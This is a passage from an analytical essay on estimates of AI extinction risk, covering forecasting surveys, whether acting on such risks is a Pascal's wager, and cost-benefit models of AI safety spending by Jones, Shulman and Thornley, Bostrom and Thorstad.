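Cantrill's request for biologists is fair, but their judgement may be less reassuring than he expects. A survey at the start of 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that in another study, biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with dangerous biological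 work. A high rating can mean that a model would help someone with basic training create a threat, which is serious but far short of killing everyone.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tried to fit the claim into a standard formula, in which risk equals hazard (the chance of a harmful event) × exposure (the value of what it could damage) × vulnerability (how badly it would damage it). The exposure could be every human life until the sun burns out. But people describe the hazard only as "AI", which could mean almost anything, and the vulnerability depends on the scenario. If an engineered virus does the killing, the virus is the hazard, and whether anyone can make such a virus is a question for other sciences. If it is possible, someone may eventually do it without AI. Benthall therefore finds it odd that people worry about AI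 and not about weak public health institutions.

Benthall is right that a single p(doom) hides several questions that AI researchers aren't trained to answer. A related complaint in the AI newsletter Interconnects is that people mean very different things by "existential risk." But separating the questions doesn't make the answers reassuring. If AI lets someone build a lethal virus ten years before there is a vaccine, AI has increased the danger even though the virus causes the deaths. Benthall treats the fear that AI itself will dominate humanity as a separate problem and would like social scientists to study it, for instance by asking how easily people could sabotage a hostile AI's supply of energy and parts.

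### How much the answers depend on the question

If the estimates reflected stable beliefs, small changes in wording shouldn't affect them much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median chance of extinction was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and the answers about timing varied more. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years, which implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

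The effect was even larger among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing some examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

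The institute changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. The first answer is far too high to call Pascalian, while the second is close to the probabilities critics had in mind. The institute made this comparison only with the public, so nobody knows how far a list of rare events would lower experts' estimates. Their estimates might fall less, because experts who have thought about AI for years probably have firmer views and superforecasters are used to working with odds.

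Low response rates have a more limited effect. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered. If the other 85% would all have put the chance of extinction at zero, the mean for the first version of the question would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4% (0.15 × 16.2%), and the median would fall to zero. Even on that extreme assumption, the mean is too high for a Pascal's wager. This is some evidence of what researchers believe, but it doesn't show that they have good reasons for believing it.

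Debate should bring estimates closer together if people are responding to evidence they can share. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that this didn't happen in the 2022 tournament, where neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run forecasts to be higher than they were.

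This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers mostly reflect what people believed at the start. It also counts against the sceptics' numbers, since the sceptics didn't change their estimates either. But both groups still treated the question as open to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in which they worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

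### What forecasting records can show

By mid-2025, several of the tournament's questions about AI had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
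| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

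Worried forecasters have done fairly well on questions about what AI can do. Epoch AI reviewed a 2025 forecasting survey whose 421 participants were mostly early in their careers. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Participants expected the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, to rise from 2% to 40% within the year, and it reached 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

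These results weaken the case for dismissing the danger on the grounds that AI was progressing slowly. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that if someone is always surprised by the pace of AI, we should be slower to trust them when they call it hype. Her argument is sound for claims about what AI will be able to do, but an estimate of extinction risk also depends on what happens after someone builds a very powerful AI.

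Suppose a superforecaster gives such an AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 0.76% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her overall estimate is then 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the tournament. If rapid progress convinces her that the AI will certainly arrive, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. To reach 3%, she would also have to raise her estimate of the chance that the AI kills everyone if it arrives, which she might do if she thinks an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. But no test so far has measured how likely a superintelligent AI is to kill everyone.

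The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in its tournament and their estimates of long-run risks. So neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it about extinction.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Hickman makes the same point about calling the risk "negligible", which is also a forecast. These replies succeed against the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because that claim needs the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

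Narayanan and Kapoor have a better defence in a footnote, where they argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, and it doesn't require a low estimate of the risk. But it has little bearing on a donor deciding what to fund or a young researcher deciding what to work on, because neither is forcing anyone to do anything. The original argument about Pascal's wager was mostly about such people, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful for private decisions.

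A very low estimate needs better support than a moderate one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the answer holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a calculation gives one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Booch can be confident that the oxygen in his room won't all move into a corner, because well-tested physics supports that prediction, but he has no comparable theory of what a superintelligent AI would do.

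The numbers in a correction like this are also guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, because a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. But that uncertainty makes an estimate of one in a billion harder to defend. A critic can't consistently claim both that nobody knows the probability and that it is too small to matter.

Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision either. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a possible loss of $1,000. By expected value, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above one in 1,000. Someone who refuses is acting as if the chance were lower, unless she has another reason, such as the principle about freedom. The two groups in the institute's follow-up project, whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%, would both buy the precaution. If it cost $10, the threshold would be 1%, and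 only the first group would buy it. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to justify cheap precautions, and the missing evidence matters most for expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high, and a policy modest enough to be worthwhile when the risk is negligible may be too weak to help when it is high.

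Stating the number also lets other people find mistakes that they couldn't find if the estimate were only "very unlikely". Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. Hickman doesn't say so, but these figures contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times his stated total.

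Forecasters can also give a range. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to show the full range of possible values, more than half of which fall below 3%. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but an expected value calculation still has to use the average, which the highest values dominate, as they did with Szabo's billion-dollar prize. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting a high average like this instead of a more typical value, but the average is the right number to report for a decision based on expected value.

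Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends replacing the single probability with two measures, Belief and Plausibility. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

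A p(doom) of 25% can likewise describe very different states of knowledge. It could mean 25% certainty that there will be a catastrophe and 75% certainty that there won't. It could also mean 0.1% certainty that there will be one, 0.3% certainty that there won't, and 99.6% ignorance. The ratio of the first two numbers is the same in both cases, so each gives a probability of 25%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Those questions would have improved the argument over Hubinger's post, where his critics assumed that 10% implied knowledge he may never have claimed.

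Ranges are a better way to report ignorance, but people still need a rule for acting on them. With 99.6% ignorance, the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and its Plausibility is 99.7%. A government that acted only on Belief would ignore every new danger until the evidence came in. Pascal's mugger could easily exploit a government that acted only on Plausibility, because a claim that nobody can refute is highly plausible in this sense, however silly it is.

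### Whether this is still Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor bring up Pascal's wager themselves. They argue that if extinction counts as an unfathomably large loss because it prevents every future life, then preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. The quality of the probability estimate then hardly matters, since the conclusion would be the same at 10% or at one in a billion.

Critics also argue that nobody can support a 1% estimate for a catastrophe affecting billions of people, and that this matters because even a 1% chance would justify drastic policies. This objection is separate from Pascal's wager when it is made against someone who would change her mind if the risk turned out to be one in a million. She is making an ordinary claim about evidence, and better evidence could prove her wrong. The complaint that her numbers are ungrounded is often a good one. It becomes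 an objection about Pascal's wager only when it is made against someone who values the future so highly that no believable estimate would change what she does.

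## Whether the case for acting needs astronomical stakes

Someone can value the future far less than that and still have reason to work on AI risk. In October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) why he had joined the advisory panel of an institute where mathematicians could work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had just won a Fields Medal and was giving up mathematical research to do this work himself. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is 8.2 billion people × 0.001, and it leaves out everyone not yet born.

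Gowers assumed the 0.1 points for the sake of argument, and he was very unsure how worried to be. Counting only the living limits the stakes, so the argument fails if the probability is small enough. The 10^-8 reduction in Bostrom's smaller calculation would save an expected 82 lives instead of 100 million. Matthews's 10^-17 would save less than a ten-millionth of an expected life. If the whole risk from AI were only 10^-10, removing it completely would save less than one expected life.

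### The value of a statistical life

Governments already have a way to decide how much a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. Economists ask people what they would pay for one, or look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. (Nobody is agreeing to die for that amount.)

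At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Economists measured that rate on risks of around one in 10,000, so applying it to a risk a hundred times larger is a stretch, and many people don't have $100,000 to spend. But even a figure several times smaller would justify a good deal of spending.

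Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates of these risks, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

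They then propose a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the benefit to Americans is:

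- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 = about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion, after discounting for a ten-year wait

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate that federal agencies normally use. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

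The result depends most on how much the programme reduces the risk. If it lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs. To defend the 0.1 figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about our own, and say that the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment explains what the figure means but gives no evidence for it.

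Most of the money would go on pandemics, and up to $10 billion would go on AI safety and governance. On the cautious inputs, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. A decade of well-funded research could plausibly do that if the risk from AI is several per cent, but not if it is one in a billion.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their case for a political reason. They think the argument from astronomical stakes "overshoots", because a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone else and train to rebuild civilization. Voters would remove such a government. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this and, they argue, would reduce existential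 risk by almost as much, because the best measures for protecting humanity's future also save lives now, and further measures achieve less. For example, if a deadly virus has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilization, the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers that risk to 0.5%, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

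### Jones's estimate

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. His model makes these baseline assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at a single moment ten years from now.
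- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million today, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time:

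| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. On average, the best share to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero at a risk of 0.1% with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

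These percentages look far too high, even by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person at the $56,000 of yearly consumption he uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. If I correct for this, the first dollar spent under the baseline assumptions returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2.4%.

 

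Jones's general point can still hold after this correction, because his assumption about effectiveness is pessimistic. Under his baseline, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI would lower the risk by less than one in 500,000, well short of the one in 65,000 it needs. If the first few billion dollars go to unusually good research, they could easily do better. The two papers differ mainly over how much the money would reduce the risk, and neither has much evidence about that.

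### AI's benefits and the cost of delay

Cutting the risk may also mean giving up some of what AI offers. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should use it for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If extra income loses its value faster than that, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use it at all under either assumption.

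*The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that fairly risk-averse people should accept very little danger of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. But Jones notes that if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people may reasonably accept much larger risks, because they then stand to gain more life as well as lose it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this exception a long way. He counts only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have 1,400 if it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if:

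(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom accounts for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but longer if people care less about the distant future.

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. If we count only people alive today, the same reduction saves 82 million lives in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 16 months. So if superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, more people would die during a longer delay than the reduction would save. Most of the case for a long pause therefore depends on counting future generations.

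In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as his overall view. It is meant to serve the interests of existing people, but some of them object to the case for speeding up. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls that case abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

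The 97% figure depends on a medical revolution that nobody can promise. It also isn't a reason to oppose research done while AI development continues, such as the work of Gowers's mathematicians, because that research doesn't delay anyone's cure. An international treaty to slow AI down might delay cures, but Tsimerman expects a treaty to do far more for safety than mathematics will, at least in the short term. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can't guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay without knowing the minimum that safety research will achieve.

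*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A cost-benefit analysis can't settle whether it would, so it has to take the probability of harm from somewhere else.

### Why high risk weakens the astronomical argument

People who want others to take extinction seriously usually stress how likely it is. If the risk is higher, reducing it could save more of the people alive today. But a higher risk also makes a long future less likely, and the argument from astronomical stakes depends on a long future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

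His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v. Every century also has the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Let F be the value of the future if humanity gets through the present century. F consists of this century's v plus a chance of 1 − r of being in the same position a century later:

- F = v + (1 − r)F, so F = v/r

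Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through the century rises by fr. The gain is that extra chance multiplied by the value of the future:

- fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth five centuries, and halving this century's risk raises the chance of reaching it by ten percentage points, a gain worth half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, the future is worth 50 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises the chance by one point, which is again worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v, the value of a single century of human life.

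Pessimism about risk weakens the case for acting even more when reductions are measured in percentage points. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20% per century, and half a century if it is 2%. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives assumes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity could expect only about five of those centuries, and his 10^-8 reduction in risk would save an expected 50 lives instead of 100 million.

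Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the larger figure, but none produces an astronomical value. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of that number, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth five-ninths of a century.

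The case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive today doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million expected lives, even if humanity dies out in the next century. Thorstad accepts that some of this work may be worth doing for people alive today, and says his argument does little to challenge that case.

### If the danger passes

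The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that a civilization with powerful new technology enters a "time of perils", and that it becomes much safer if it learns to manage what it has invented. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to a much lower level. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth:

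fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

S is the value of the safe future. The first term is never more than v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. Thorstad calculates what removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth, in centuries:

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
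| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument from astronomical stakes works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to go to great lengths to survive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might as well enjoy the time left.

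Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably kill a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that risk can then rise for a time before falling, and that faster growth may bring the safe period sooner. Thorstad objects that an earlier version by Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety,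 although each country would rather let others pay.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that giving humanity only a tiny chance of lasting a billion years would be overconfident. It adds that even a constant extinction risk could be much lower than people assume. The Stern Review used 0.1% a year, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable should expect humanity to last about 5,500 more years, compared with about 1,000 on Stern's figure alone. That is much longer, but still far short of a billion years.

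Thorstad sets aside the reply that matters most for AI, which is that a superintelligence that shared human goals might end the dangerous period itself by preventing wars and stopping engineered pandemics. Humanity would then have a long, safe future if it survived the risk from AI. If the risk is 20% this century and one in ten million in each later century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 200,000 centuries.

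Few people would be certain that the future will be that safe. Someone who gives it a 1% chance still gets an expected gain of about 2,000 centuries, without relying on a tiny probability. If she gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, that possibility adds only a five-thousandth of a century, much less than the tenth of a century that the same reduction in risk is worth in Thorstad's simplest model.

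## The chance that one person's effort makes a difference

Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth would take a government or a whole field of research, and one donor or researcher changes the risk by far less. A critic can therefore accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, but still doubt that anyone should act on such a small chance of making a difference.

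Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, objects to some AI safety donations. He compares paying a stranger who promises alien technology with paying people to prevent an AI catastrophe when their work "doesn't seem to have anything to do with AI". In both cases the prize is enormous and the recipient is very unlikely to deliver it. Cohen supports AI safety work, as he supports looking for alien life, but he wants the money to go where the likely return is highest. His objection is about whether the funded work would help, so raising p(doom) from 10% to 50% wouldn't answer it.

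### The stranger and the coin

Thornley's April 2026 post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* explains why, using the example of a stranger who offers to fix God's coin toss. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but ten bajillion people depend on the coin, so paying him saves ten of them in expectation. His offer is still a mugging, even though the probability of hell is 50%.

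One reader said he might well pay, because a world with such a coin would be too strange for his ordinary beliefs to apply. But he accepted that the offer would still be a mugging if the coin were replaced by an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth.

Thornley also thinks the critics are wrong about the size of the chance. He argues that the situation is unsettled, and reckons that you are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and chief executives who will make the big decisions. He doesn't give a figure, though a commenter asked for one. If each step in a chain of four had a one in ten chance of success, you would sway the decision-maker one time in 10,000. With a one in 100 chance at each step, it would be one time in 100 million. Both are much better than one in a bajillion, but they differ by a factor of 10,000, and a president who listens to you may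 still fail to prevent anything. This closeness to decision-makers also isn't specific to AI, since nearly everyone is four steps from a president on every other subject.

### One dollar in a large project

Yudkowsky gave a different answer in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*. He accepted that one more dollar only slightly raises a large project's chance of success. He would call giving that dollar a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and supporters used the size of the payoff to stop people asking whether the next dollar should go elsewhere.

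On this view, you should first judge the whole project, then your share of it. The stranger in the alley fails the first test because he either can fix the coin or can't, and a million more wallets wouldn't make it more likely that he can. A LessWrong reader of Thornley's post changed the story so that each wallet adds one bajillionth to the chance of heaven. In that version, a bajillion wallets would guarantee that everyone is saved, but if everyone follows a rule of refusing, everyone goes to hell.

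Yudkowsky's answer is weakest on what counts as the project. AI safety research as a whole might have a good chance of reducing the risk while a particular organization has almost none. Cohen's complaint is about the organization receiving the donation, so a donor can't answer it by citing the field's prospects.

### The comparison with voting

People who vote in national elections already act on very small chances. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the probability that the voter's state would be needed to win the electoral college by the probability that, if it was needed, the state's vote would be tied. The chance was one in 60 million for the average voter and about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and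 Colorado, where it was highest.

A selfish voter with a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election should probably stay at home. But Gelman (2012), in *why it can be rational to vote*, counts the benefit to everyone else. If electing the better candidate is worth $50 to each of 300 million people, the total benefit is $15 billion, and a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $1,500. A one in 60 million chance is worth $250.

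A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter but also means more people benefit. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a short proof by Toby Ord that these two effects roughly cancel in a simple election that isn't a foregone conclusion. Suppose that 10 million people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. About five million of the possible vote counts put the underdog ahead, so on average each has a probability of 10% ÷ 5 million, or one in 50 million. If the forecast has a single peak, on the favourite's side, counts become more likely as they approach it. A tie is closer to the peak than any underdog victory, so its probability is at least one in 50 million. Doubling the number of voters halves this minimum probability and doubles the number of people affected.

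The voting example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a one in 10 million chance is never worth acting on, but it is less useful as evidence about AI. Gelman and his colleagues had state polls and election forecasts, and nobody has anything similar for extinction. Voting also takes an hour, which is far less than a career spent on AI risk. A commenter on Thornley's post said that people should vote because democracy needs most of them to, whatever the chance of a tie, and anyone who votes for that reason isn't acting on a tiny chance of deciding the election.

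### An illustrative case

The following figures are invented, but they show how large a donor's chance has to be. Suppose that $10 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar contributes equally. For a donation of $1,000:

- $1,000 ÷ $10 billion = 10^-7 of the money
- 10^-7 × 0.01 = 10^-9, the donor's difference probability
- 10^-9 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 expected lives

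So a one-in-a-billion chance saves, in expectation, about eight people now alive, at roughly $120 each. For comparison, the philosopher Petra Kosonen assumes that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, according to a summary of her paper on tiny probabilities and the far future. At that rate, $1,000 saves a quarter of a life.

The table changes the inputs by factors of 1,000. Its last column uses Bostrom's modest estimate of 10^16 future lives.

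| Assumption | Donor's chance | Expected lives, people now alive | Expected lives, future people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million buys the one-point reduction | 10^-6 | 8,200 | 10 billion |
| $10 billion buys it | 10^-9 | 8.2 | 10 million |
| $10 billion buys a thousandth of it | 10^-12 | 0.008 | 10,000 |
| $10 billion buys a millionth of it | 10^-15 | 0.000008 | 10 |
| $10 billion buys a billionth of it | 10^-18 | 0.000000008 | 0.01 |

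The donation beats malaria nets in the first two rows, even counting only people now alive. It loses in the last row, even counting 10^16 future people. The charge of Pascalian reasoning is strongest in the two rows between, because there the donation does almost nothing for people now alive and looks excellent only if the future is enormous.

The second row leaves little room for error, because the nets save more of the people now alive if the $10 billion lowers the risk by less than about 0.03 percentage points. The result also depends on the baseline risk. A one-point reduction is a tenth of a 10% risk. If the money removes a tenth of whatever the risk is, the donation saves about 0.3 lives at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, roughly the same as the nets, and about 0.1 at the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project.

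Kosonen's figure for AI is a hundred times less favourable than the illustration. She follows the cautious estimate in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so $10,000 would lower it by one in 10 billion. That would save an expected 0.8 lives among people now alive, about a third of what the nets save. But she calculates that AI safety would save more lives than the nets if humanity can expect to last just 265 years, with a population of 11 billion. A donor who accepts her figures has to care about future generations to prefer AI safety, but doesn't have to assume that humanity will spread across galaxies.

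### How small is too small

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which defends work on AI safety, warns that people can learn to reason about odds of one in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. That is a fair warning about intuition, but the donor in the example can calculate her odds instead of picturing them. She has to judge whether $10 billion would lower the risk by something like one percentage point, which is also hard, and then divide to find the effect of her own donation.

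Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, at or above which he thinks people shouldn't worry about Pascal's mugging at all. One of his examples is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and hold a briefing before each take-off on how they would handle one. Skipping a single briefing would probably do no harm, so each one prevents only a minute fraction of a crash on average. Most people admire this diligence, and nobody calls it a case of Pascal's mugging.

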